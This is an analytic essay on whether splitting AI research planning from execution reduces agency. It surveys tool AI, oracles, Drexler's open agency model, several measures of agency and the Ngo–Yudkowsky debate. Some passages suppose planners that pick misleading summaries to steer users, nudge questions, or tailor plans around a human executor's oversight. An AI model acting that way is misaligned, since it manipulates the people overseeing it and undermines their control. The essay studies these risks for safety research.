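# Whether splitting research planning from execution reduces AI agency

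## What does it mean to separate planning research from carrying it out?

AI systems now help scientists decide which experiments to run, and some also run them. Some proposals for safer scientific AI separate these two jobs. One system, the planner, writes a research plan that covers what to find out, which experiments or analyses to use, in what order, and how to respond to the results. An executor, which can be a person, a machine or another AI system, then carries out the plan. Supporters of this separation hold that such a planner is less of an agent than a system that does both jobs.

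Agency here means the capacity to choose and act to bring about goals. It is a matter of degree, and researchers disagree about how to measure it (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, for instance, base it on three pillars). The planner alone may have a different degree of agency from the planner and executor together. For example, a planner could have little agency by itself even if the combined system ran a laboratory day and night.

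Suppose a group of researchers wants to know why a lithium-ion battery loses capacity, and they have two hypotheses. One is electrolyte breakdown, in which the liquid that carries lithium ions between the electrodes decomposes and uses up lithium. The other is lithium plating, in which lithium builds up as metal on the surface of the negative electrode during charging instead of entering it. The planner can recommend a chemical analysis of a used cell, which requires cutting the cell open and destroying it. It can recommend another charging test, which is cheap but may give much the same curve under either hypothesis. Or it can recommend first building a sensor that fits inside the cell. The sensor is the most interesting option for the question of agency because it takes time and money now and is useful only through later experiments.

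### The claim and the two replies to it

In its strongest form, the claim is that a system that only writes plans is not an agent in the ordinary sense, because an agent keeps acting until the world matches its goal. Suppose the planner writes "run A, and if A finds no metallic lithium, run B", and stops. It has worked out which experiment would best tell the hypotheses apart, but it has not opened a cell or ordered any parts. If the researchers throw the plan away, the planner does not argue, try again or look for another route to the same end. On this view, the combined system is also less agentic, because someone else carries out the plan and can refuse to.

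Critics reply that a detailed plan is itself an action, since it changes the world through whoever follows it. The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this point in 2021. Critics also argue that good research planning needs the long-range modelling of consequences that defines agents.

The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of separation. Existing systems differ in who carries out the plan, how detailed it is, and whether the results go back to the planner.

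### Who executes

Google's Co-Scientist helps plan research, but people do the laboratory work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a research goal in ordinary language, searches the literature, and proposes hypotheses and experimental protocols. Scientists can add constraints and ideas of their own, or criticise its output. In one trial, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and researchers then tested candidates on cells in the laboratory.

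Even in this seemingly clean case, the system does a lot before a scientist reads anything. Specialised components generate proposals, criticise them, rank them against each other in a tournament and rewrite them. Gottweis and colleagues, who built the system, followed this process over 203 research goals and found that later proposals scored higher than early ones on the system's own rating. They also describe the system's "agentic nature", by which they mean that it criticises its own output and uses tools such as web search. They may be using the word loosely, but their description suggests that a system that does no laboratory work can still have some of the qualities people associate with agents.

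In other cases, software carries out the plan. In *EnzymeRSI* (2026), which designs enzymes, the planning side specifies the objective, the candidate enzymes, what to measure, how to replicate the measurements, and the budget. A separate system, ProtoPilot, turns these requirements into a protocol and control code for laboratory devices, checks them against the available materials and instruments, and submits the job. Another layer schedules and runs the job.

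ProtoPilot is hard to classify as only a planner or only an executor. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), the paper about it, presents protocol writing, code generation and robotic execution as a single workflow that tracks experimental feedback throughout. ProtoPilot is the executor relative to the enzyme planner, but it also does a good deal of planning itself. Similarly, if the battery researchers sent "run experiment A" to an automated laboratory, something would still have to decide which cell to cut open, how to prepare the sample, and what to do if the sample spoils. A split divides decisions between planner and executor, but those labels don't show how many decisions each one makes.

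A single model can also do both jobs, writing the plan in one session and carrying it out in another with different instructions and tools. This separation is easy to set up and just as easy to remove by changing settings, because it depends on how people run the model.

At the far end are systems with no gap between planning and execution. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, describes early "AI Scientist" systems that go from ideas through experiments to a finished manuscript, with people only setting the question and judging the final output. Yet *OmniScientist* (2025) gives the main components of a typical AI Scientist as "intelligent planning" and "automated execution", joined in a loop. Having separate planning and execution modules therefore can't be what lowers agency, because fully automated systems have them too. If the split reduces agency, it does so through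 whatever sits between the modules, such as a person with the power to refuse, or a limit on which tools the planner can reach.

### How detailed the plan is

A planner can hand over just a question, such as whether the cells that fade fastest contain metallic lithium. It can hand over an outline, such as trying A first, B if A finds nothing, and C only if both fail. Or it can write a protocol that specifies every step, including the voltage to which the technician discharges the cell, the gas in the glovebox, the solvent and the rinsing time.

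In *PRISM* (2026), planning extends to the experimental protocol. Language-model components draft the experimental steps, criticise and validate them, then convert them into a format that coordinates several robots: a liquid handler, a moving arm, and machines that seal and unseal plates. No person needs to intervene between steps. The enzyme planner above stops earlier, after deciding what to test, what to measure and what to spend.

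A more detailed plan leaves fewer decisions to the executor. A technician who receives only the question about metallic lithium still has to choose the experiment, and might well choose one the planner never considered. Given a two-hundred-line protocol, the same technician can do little except follow it or refuse. Conditional instructions remove further decisions. A plan with the line "if A is inconclusive, build the sensor" settles how the laboratory will respond to a result before anyone has seen it. A planner that writes the protocol therefore determines much more of what happens in the laboratory than one that only asks the question, even though it has no more physical reach.

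### Whether results return to the planner

In an open loop, the planner sets the whole plan before execution starts and has no further role. In a closed loop, the results return to the planner, which revises the plan. An open-loop battery planner recommends A, then B, and gets no information about what was in the cell. A closed-loop planner gets the chemical analysis and may then drop hypothesis 1 and request the sensor.

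Recent systems tend to feed results back into planning. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggests experiments, interprets the results and updates its hypotheses. The system in *EnzymeRSI* learns from a sound sample with low activity as valid evidence, but handles missing measurements and instrument faults separately to diagnose what went wrong in execution. Feedback can also come from people, as when a scientist tells Co-Scientist what is wrong with a proposal and asks for a better one.

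These differences need not go together, so "the planner only plans" is an uninformative description. A person who exactly follows a protocol detailed enough for a robot, and reports the readings every evening, gives the planner more control over the laboratory than a robot that receives one short plan and never reports back. In this comparison, the arrangement with human execution is the more agent-like one, even though human execution sounds safer.

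### Tool AI

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety work. The version people still argue about appeared in 2012, in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent.

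Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best one, which the user can follow or ignore. He described two programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. In the battery case, P might be how well an experiment would distinguish the two hypotheses, and the tool would print "A, then C, then B" with its reasons.

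Karnofsky concluded that, because neither step of the tool program instructs it to maximise anything in the world, describing the program as wanting something is a category error and there is no reason to expect it to deceive its user. He added that wherever programmers can isolate the calculating step, they can have the program report its results to the user instead of acting on them, and that this was true of most or all modern software. The quiz-playing computer Watson answered questions aloud on television, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky was less sure that intelligence in general always separates into considering actions, scoring them and only then acting.

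The Google Maps analogy fits route-finding better than research. Google Maps already has its map, while a research planner is needed because the data set D is missing something, and its whole output is a proposal for getting it. Karnofsky considered the worry that a tool might need to collect data, which looks like something an agent does. He answered that the tool treats D as fixed and, if more data would help, displays what it suggests collecting and why. Option C, the sensor, is such a suggestion. Karnofsky added that people could later let the tool skip some steps of human review, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. That is sensible engineering, but it is also a way for a tool to become a closed loop with no people in it.

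Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the same year, arguing that Karnofsky had overestimated how normal tools are. People notice the software that talks to them, but much software never consults anyone, because human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little. He also criticized the second step, which looks harmless, because somebody has to specify what counts as a good summary. If the program selects summaries by how well things turn out afterwards rather than by how accurately the user understands the forecast, it will select a false summary that steers the user to a high-scoring outcome over a true one that doesn't. A reader of the exchange proposed having the program plan for an imaginary user who always follows the advice, then show that plan to the real user. This removes the reward for persuasion, since the imaginary user needs no persuading, but it doesn't improve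 the plan. In the reader's example, a program with the goal of making its user happy would now openly recommend drugs.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) later wrote that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction was a likely reason experts weren't worried about advanced AI. He no longer believed the experts had such reasons, and had come to think that no established field had the relevant expertise. This change in his view of experts leaves the two-step argument largely unaffected.

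### Oracles

Related work concerns AI oracles. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

A planner that answers the question "which experiment next?" fits this definition well enough, but Karnofsky insisted that his tool was something else. He read the oracle literature as describing an agent in a box, with its goals intact and only its means of acting reduced. His tool was supposed to have no goals to begin with. Separating planning from execution takes away means of acting, as the box does. Whether the planner has goals depends on its internal workings, which the separation doesn't change.

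*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists some ways an oracle's goals could influence users through its answers. For example, its answers might nudge users towards easy and useless questions. Similarly, a battery planner scored on how often its predictions come true would do well by always recommending experiment B, whose result everyone can guess.

### Drexler's open agency model

Karnofsky separated one program from its user. By early 2023 Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, had proposed dividing the whole process of completing a task among several systems and people. Generative models, which can give varied responses to the same prompt, write many different plans. Other systems, with people involved, compare and criticise the plans and help to select one. Task-oriented agents then carry it out in small steps, under schedules and budgets, while independent monitoring guides revisions.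 In the battery example, several models would propose programmes of experiments, critics would discard most of them, and a robot would carry out only its assigned step, such as opening one cell by Thursday.

Drexler contrasts this with the "unitary agent", which has its own goals, forms its plans in private and acts on them itself. He gives several reasons why his arrangement is not such an agent. The planning model gets its goal from a prompt, so it has no goal of its own to defend when someone changes that goal. Most plans are discarded. The components that carry out the chosen plan must be able to understand it, which makes it harder to keep secret, and their tasks are bounded. His argument rests on a view of large language models as text generators that do not seek goals, although he grants that they can simulate characters who do.

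He also says explicitly that the model describes roles and how they relate, not the systems that fill them. One very capable AI model could in principle write the plans, judge them and execute them. This makes the proposal flexible, but it also makes it depend heavily on what "independent" means. If the critic is the same AI model as the planner, it may well share the planner's blind spots.

A commenter under Drexler's post raised a different doubt, about how much the judging contributes. On a generous estimate, reviewers could read at most about four billion proposals. Picking one of them conveys log₂(4 billion), or roughly 32 bits (four bytes), of information about the reviewers' preferences. A serious proposal runs to thousands of bytes, and the rest comes from the generator. By the same arithmetic, researchers who choose between A, B and C contribute at most 1.6 bits. Those bits can matter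 enormously, since a refusal is only one bit and stops everything, but it would be a stretch to say that people who pick from a list have done the planning. The commenter thought repeated feedback on pairs of proposals would carry far more of people's preferences into the result.

The most direct objection in the comments is that a system of many parts can still defend its goals, as corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies do. Even if each component is sound, the whole may drift in a direction that none of them was heading. Drexler could fairly answer that corporations and regimes consist of people with salaries and careers to protect, whereas a planning model that starts afresh with each prompt has neither. That answer is harder to apply to ants, because no single ant holds the colony's goals, yet the colony pursues them, presumably because natural selection worked on colonies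 as wholes. These examples don't show that a pipeline of planners, critics and robots would behave like an ant colony, but they do show that having many parts is not enough to make a system's goals easy to change. The obvious next step, which the commenter asked for, is to analyse whether the goals of concrete architectures are easy to change.

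## Which measures of agency fall when a system only plans?

Suppose an AI model plans battery experiments and also controls the robot that performs them. If a technician carries out the plans instead, the model's training, knowledge and way of choosing experiments stay the same, so any fall in agency has to come from losing the robot. The size of that fall depends on how we define agency and on whether we apply the definition to the planner alone or to the planner and technician together. People who argue about planners often switch between the two.

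### Affordances, goals and intelligence

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as depending on three properties, each of which comes in degrees. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, and argues that such a system could design good experiments without being an agent.

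The first pillar of agency for Bengio and colleagues is affordances, the actions a system can take to change the world. Their limiting case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely unable to move, and who they say has no affordances, however intelligent. Some people with the syndrome can still act through others, as the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby did when he dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid while an assistant took down the letters. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that an AI inside an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can interact with its operators. A planner that loses its robot has far fewer affordances, but it keeps some because somebody reads its plans.

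Goal-directedness, in their sense, means preferring one outcome in the environment to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained purely to report accurate probabilities is not, though it acquires a preference if its developers give one class double weight. A language model trained only to model human text has no goals either, but the later training that turns it into an assistant usually supplies some, and a user can supply others in the prompt. Disconnecting the robot doesn't remove any of these goals. If the model learned in training to prefer finding lithium plating, perhaps because dramatic findings earned better scores, it still has that preference and can express it through the experiments it recommends. Intelligence, which covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it, is also unchanged.

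So the split lowers one of the three pillars, affordances. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control of it. Elsewhere in the paper they go beyond danger and claim that removing one pillar eliminates agency altogether, which fits badly with their view that agency comes in degrees. If the pillars work like factors in a product, removing one does eliminate agency, but the other two can make up for one that is merely reduced to a tenth. Bengio and colleagues seem aware of this, because their own design restricts both goal-directedness and affordances as a precaution. A planner with a technician has only its affordances restricted, and those only partially.

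They also describe how a user could undo their restrictions by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and reporting what happens. This fairly describes a planner paired with an executor that follows its instructions.

A finer division of agency has four parts: goals, the capacity to implement, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. It suits the claim better because it separates planning from intelligence in general and treats it as something a system could have by itself. A planner takes a goal and a description of the situation and returns a recommended action. The researchers supply the goal and the technician carries out the action, so the planner needs no goals of its own and no capacity to implement. Awareness of the situation can belong to the people or to the planner. One battery planner might know only what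 the researchers type into the prompt, while another reads the stock list, the equipment log and the staff calendar. Neither can handle a cell, but the second has more of what an agent needs. A planner could conceivably have no goals of its own, but the division doesn't guarantee this, and builders might find that strong planning capacity comes with goals.

### Directness and efficacy

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but does not specify where agency begins. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed for a measurable objective. Long-term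 planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions over a long horizon.

Handing the plans to a technician lowers directness but doesn't change the other three measures. The researchers still say only "find out why these cells fade", and the planner still works out how. Planning to build the sensor first is still long-term planning, even if a technician builds it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four properties and illustrates directness with an example from computer security. A chatbot often does harm when a user runs the malicious code it wrote, whereas a more agentic system can break into a website itself.

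But on this definition, directness falls only when a human comes between the planner and the world. If the planner's output goes to another program that writes robot code and submits the job, as in the enzyme system described earlier, directness does not fall. Chan and colleagues observe that many factory robots are highly autonomous, in that they run for long periods without an operator, but have no agency because they do only what the factory set them up to do. A laboratory robot that follows a complete protocol is much the same. It supplies the physical contact with the world, while the planner has nearly everything else on the list.

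*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it works in (simulated, physical or "mediated"). In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output, decide and act. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact score 2, 3 and 4 in a mediated environment, and 3, 4 and 5 in a physical one. Replacing the robot with a technician therefore lowers the planner's efficacy by one level if the size of its impact stays the same.

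A difference of one level is small. A planner with intermediate impact through people scores 3, the same as a machine with constrained impact on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these figures as rough guidance that needs refining, so the exact tie means little, but it fits the earlier point that a planner doesn't necessarily have less control when humans carry out its plans.

Autonomy, defined as acting without external direction or control, is harder to score because it depends on what counts as the task. If the task is writing research plans, the planner still does it unaided, so its autonomy hasn't changed. But if the task is finding out why batteries fade, the planner now depends on someone else for every experiment, so its autonomy has dropped. Goal complexity and generality don't fall under either definition of the task. High goal complexity means breaking a goal into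 many subgoals, then balancing and sequencing them, which roughly describes writing a research plan.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, at 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. They score Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at 3, 3, 4 and 3. Because these are different models, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the higher goal complexity to better reasoning, the gap can't be attributed to tools alone. To isolate the effect of separating planning from execution, someone would have to score the same model with and without its tools.

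Empowerment is a mathematical measure of how far a system's actions can influence what it later senses. An open-loop planner senses nothing after handing over its plan, so its empowerment is zero even if the plan keeps a laboratory busy for a year. The measure evidently leaves out a planner's effects on things it never senses, which can be large.

Other accounts treat planning and execution as parts of a single capacity. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an agent by a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Their planning capacity consists of formulating sequences of actions and carrying them out, so a system that only plans has only the first part. They note that people don't usually regard AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an agent, because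 it takes no action besides predicting. A research planner is a less clear case because it recommends what to do as well as making predictions.

### Making plans and executing them

The definition of "agentic planning" in Carlsmith (2021) appears to give the most support to the claim that splitting planning from execution reduces agency. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* reserves the term for systems that both make and execute plans, using models of the world to pursue objectives. A system that only writes plans seems not to qualify, because it doesn't execute them.

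He withdraws most of this in his clarifications. He does not require any particular opportunities for action, and he allows that a system that can only answer questions may count, since giving the answer is its action. He does exclude a system that merely generates plans, such as a language model continuing a prompt that announces an excellent business plan, but only if it isn't generating the plan to promote objectives of its own.

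Two planners might both write "run A, then build the sensor". The first continues the text as a competent electrochemist would. The second chooses those words because it predicts that they will lead the laboratory to a certain result, and it would have chosen different words if it had predicted otherwise. By Carlsmith's definition, the second is an agentic planner, at least if the result is its own objective, and the first is not. Both work under the same split between planning and execution. Carlsmith grants that the outputs of such systems may not reveal which is which.

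The table compares the definitions so far. Its last column treats planner and executor as one system.

| Definition | What falls for the planner | What the split leaves alone | Planner and executor together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pillars (Bengio and colleagues) | Affordances, though not to zero | Goal-directedness, intelligence | Can have all three |
| Four parts | Capacity to implement | Planning capacity; goals and awareness, unless others supply them | Has all four |
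| Four characteristics (Chan and colleagues) | Directness, if a person executes | Underspecification, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Direct, if the executor is a machine |
| Four scales (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Efficacy, by one level at equal impact if a person executes; autonomy, on one reading | Goal complexity, generality | Efficacy at the physical level |
| Seven capacities (Chai and Railton) | The carrying-out half of planning | Most of the rest | Can have all seven |
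| Agentic planning (Carlsmith) | Nothing, if the planner selects its output to promote its objectives | The purpose behind the output | Qualifies if the plans serve an objective |

### Telling the planner about a bad technician

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to distinguish the two planners. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

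Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way the other 25%. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter then changes the setup to put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Choosing right now gives a 0.30 chance of cheese, and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that switches to the left has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions.

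The formal version distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is or what rule the mouse follows. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. As a control, the experimenter also cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its consequences, for example by putting the mouse in a random square regardless of its choice. If the mouse's rule still changes when the cheese moves, the mouse wasn't changing it to get the cheese.

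For a research planner, the technician takes the place of the ice and information takes the place of the cheese. Suppose the two battery hypotheses are equally likely, so settling the question yields one bit of information. The planner scores plans by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty it predicts from the experiments. In this example, with invented figures, "Build the sensor, then run a charging test with it" yields 0.9 bits if the technician does both steps and nothing if either is missing. "Run A, then B" yields 0.7 bits, 0.6 from A and 0.1 from B. If the technician is reliable, the planner recommends the sensor plan.

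The researchers then tell the planner that the technician always ignores the second half of a plan. The sensor plan is now worthless because nobody will use the sensor, and "run A, then B" is worth 0.6 bits. A planner that passes the test switches to A. If the technician instead ignores one half at random, "run A, then B" yields 0.35 bits on average, while "run A, then run A on another cell" yields 0.6 bits whichever half is skipped. Nobody would write that second plan for a reliable technician, so a planner that comes up with it is choosing its words for their effect in the laboratory, even though it has no robot.

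Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a human can override a system's decisions. They find that the system's best policy generally depends on how the overriding works, and their procedure still classifies the system as an agent. The technician's power to ignore the plan limits what the planner can bring about, but by this test it doesn't make the planner any less of an agent.

Not every planner would pass. The planner discussed in the debate over tool AI, which writes for an imaginary user who always follows advice, would keep recommending the sensor. It would still change its plan if it learned that opening a cell destroys the evidence of plating, so it adapts to the chemistry but not to the technician. This result is more informative than "not an agent" because it shows that the planner isn't trying to work around the person carrying out the plan.

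A system that plans for an imaginary user can still be affected by how real users behave, though. Kenton and colleagues examine a content recommender that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Its designers had hoped this would remove any incentive to manipulate people. But if the builders fit the model to records of real users, a change in how real people respond changes the model, and through it the recommendations. The same would be true of an imaginary technician fitted to the logs of real technicians.

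The control matters a good deal for language models because a model trained on thousands of memos about unreliable contractors might pad its plans out of habit. The researchers should also tell the model that the technician will run B whatever the plan says, and check whether news about the other experiments still changes what it writes. If it does, the changes don't count as choosing for effect.

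A planner can also fail the test while its makers pass it. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way, because the policy is frozen once training ends and the agency lies in the training process. A planner built on a language model can still respond to changes after training, because the news about the technician can arrive in the prompt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) allows for this with a graded version of the test. It requires actions directed at an objective, a model of their outcomes, and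 adaptation when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes. It places language models at the lowest grade of adaptation, where the system responds to context without changing its parameters, and people at the highest, because they can rethink how they learn. None of these conditions refers to the split between planner and executor.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the causal test as theoretical and hard to apply. That is fair for most systems, but the test is easier to apply to a planner that takes instructions in words, because much of the experiment consists of changing a sentence in the prompt and comparing the plans.

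### One agent or two?

The more serious criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is that the result depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. An analyst can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a related point, that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes. This matters for a divided system because the analyst has to decide whether the diagram shows the planner alone or the planner with its executor.

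One standard reinforcement learning design has a critic, which estimates the reward each action would bring, and an actor, which uses those estimates to pick an action. A detailed diagram of this design shows two agents with modest aims. The critic aims for accurate estimates, and the actor aims for a high score from the critic. A coarser diagram, which Kenton and colleagues also consider accurate, shows one agent trying to influence the world to get reward. They warn against a third diagram that doesn't treat the actor as an agent, because an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence anything.

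If a planner replaces the critic, it estimates how informative experiments A, B and C would be, and aims only to make accurate estimates. A technician always runs the experiment with the highest estimate, and aims only to follow the list. Neither is pursuing information about batteries in any interesting sense, but together they do so quite effectively. Karnofsky's tool corresponds to the planner, and his description of it could be entirely correct even if the laboratory as a whole behaves like his agent.

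The procedure of Kenton and colleagues also assigns all decisions to a single agent when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal. They regard this as a mistake for future work to fix. The procedure would treat researchers and a planner as one agent if they shared the goal of finding out why cells fade.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency depends on such choices. In the account it uses, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whoever is measuring has to make a decision before applying each of these conditions. Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary with a person holding a stick, which for some purposes is part of the person. The goal also requires a decision, because one can describe even a broken thermostat stuck at 20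 degrees as aiming at 20 degrees.

The planner's agency can therefore fall while the combined system's stays level or rises. A technician usually has more affordances than a laboratory robot, and much more common sense. Miehling and colleagues argue that, in general, a system of interacting parts can have more agency than any of the parts, and Chai and Railton allow that an organised group can itself be an agent. A planner and a capable technician may well form a more powerful agent than the same planner with a robot arm. The technician's freedom to refuse reduces the planner's share in deciding what the whole system does, but only to the extent that the technician uses it.

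### Is agency something a system can have less of?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject this kind of measurement altogether. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the social or legal setting. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn (2001), who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". They also cite a study in which some people regarded chatbots as agents after talking with them and others didn't. They criticise Chan and colleagues for writing of "increasing agency" without first defining agency, and suspect that such talk suits companies because people who see the model as the agent may blame it instead of its maker.

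On this view, disconnecting the robot cannot lower the planner's agency, because agency was never a quantity the planner had. Disconnecting the robot may change whom people hold accountable if a cell catches fire: the technician who opened it, the researcher who approved the plan, or the company that sold the planner.

Chan and colleagues already answered part of this by separating agency from responsibility. They point out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so calling something an agent need not excuse anyone. They also argue that people who rule out machine agency from the start won't notice when they are giving up their own agency.

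A defender of graded measures can add that the measures concern particular facts, such as whether a person must approve each experiment, or whether the planner writes "run A" twice after hearing about the technician. These facts don't depend on whether anyone calls the system an agent, so two observers who disagree about that word can still agree on them. The frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe doesn't prevent measurement either. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that it makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But speed also depends on a frame, and police officers measure it easily because everyone agrees to measure it relative to the road.

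There is no agreed frame for measuring agency, and Abel and colleagues admit that they don't know which principles for choosing one are defensible. There is also no accepted way to combine the separate scores, so a planner that scores lower on directness and the same on goal complexity can be said to have less agency overall only after someone decides how to weight the two measures. The social scientists' objection applies much less to a profile that states its boundary and reports each measure separately than it does to a single total. Their suspicion about motives is also worth keeping, because a company that sells a planner has good reason to draw the boundary tightly around it, where the scores are lowest. A laboratory that is about to connect the planner to a technician or a robot needs the scores for the two together.

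## Is writing a detailed plan already an action?

Suppose the battery planner writes a protocol and a technician follows it exactly. The technician does the physical work, but the planner made almost every decision, so arguably the planner has acted and the technician only carried out its action. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, in a long text conversation moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares.

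Ngo thought that people could build AI systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a system that made far better plans than any human but "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how such a system would select its plans, and why it mattered that its output went through people before reaching a laboratory or the internet. He gave the example of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that designs molecule-sized machines. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the AI sending a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory that makes proteins and a person reading the sequence and retyping it into an email.

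### Testing the argument

Yudkowsky was asking about danger, and he didn't set his argument out in steps. As an argument about agency, it goes roughly like this:

1. The planner's output has effects in the world, even if it is only text.
2. The planner selects its output for the sake of those effects.
3. Selecting an output for the sake of its effects is acting.
4. A person who passes the output on unchanged makes no difference to any of this.
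5. So the planner acts when it writes the plan, just as it would by sending instructions to the laboratory itself.

Something can affect the world without acting. Yudkowsky was right when he said earlier in the conversation that every AI output brings about outcomes in the world, but so does every bus timetable, and nobody thinks a timetable acts when passengers turn up at the time it lists.

It also seems fair to say that a system acts when it chooses words for their effects. People often act by writing, as when they sign a contract or order a pizza. Carlsmith's definition likewise allows an answer to count as an action. Limiting the word "action" to moving physical objects would imply that a general who orders an attack hasn't acted.

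The claim about the person in the middle is true of someone who retypes the text, because a typist decides only whether to press send. It is less true of a technician who may skip, reorder or replace steps.

The remaining claim is that the planner selects its output for its effects, which the DNA example assumes. A superintelligence that designs tiny machines has picked the DNA sequence because of what the molecules will do, so it hardly matters who emails it. If a program had copied the same sequence from a textbook, the email would have the same effects, but few people would call the program an agent.

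Ngo also asked why a planning system had to pick its plans by their consequences, since the visual cortex, which processes what we see, doesn't seem to pick which objects to recognise that way. Yudkowsky replied that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, and that asking for a planner that ignores consequences was like asking for water that isn't wet. In his view, the work the system does matters, not how it does it.

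This reply is persuasive about plans but less so about planners. A recipe is also a path to an outcome, but the cookbook that contains it isn't an agent. Somebody selected the recipe for its results, perhaps by trial and error, before the book existed. Similarly, a good research plan shows that some selection for results took place, but not whether the planner did the selecting when it wrote the plan.

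Soares then raised an objection he expected from readers, that a system that describes a workable plan is surely different from one that carries it out. Yudkowsky agreed. By then they were discussing a planner for hypothetical situations, and he replied that such a planner was one line of code away from being the dangerous kind of system. That is a good argument that somebody could quickly turn a planner into an agent, but it doesn't show that the planner already is one.

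### Causing, predicting and choosing

A planner can change what happens in a laboratory even if it did not predict the change, or predicted it but did not write the plan to cause it. The planner is acting in the sense Yudkowsky's argument requires only if it chooses its words to bring about the change.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) assumes that an oracle sits in a perfectly sealed box and points out that it can still affect the world through its answers. Whether such an oracle is an agent, even an indirect one that acts only through its readers, depends on how it picks its answers.

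To test one way of picking them, Armstrong trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company's profit was a random draw around its own average. If someone saw it, the profit was 70% of that draw plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6, and was forecast to make 6, therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

The network learned only from "erased" episodes, in which nobody read the forecast. It became good at forecasting profits under those conditions, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits. Its training never rewarded this effect or included an example of it. This is a clear case of causing an effect without predicting or choosing it.

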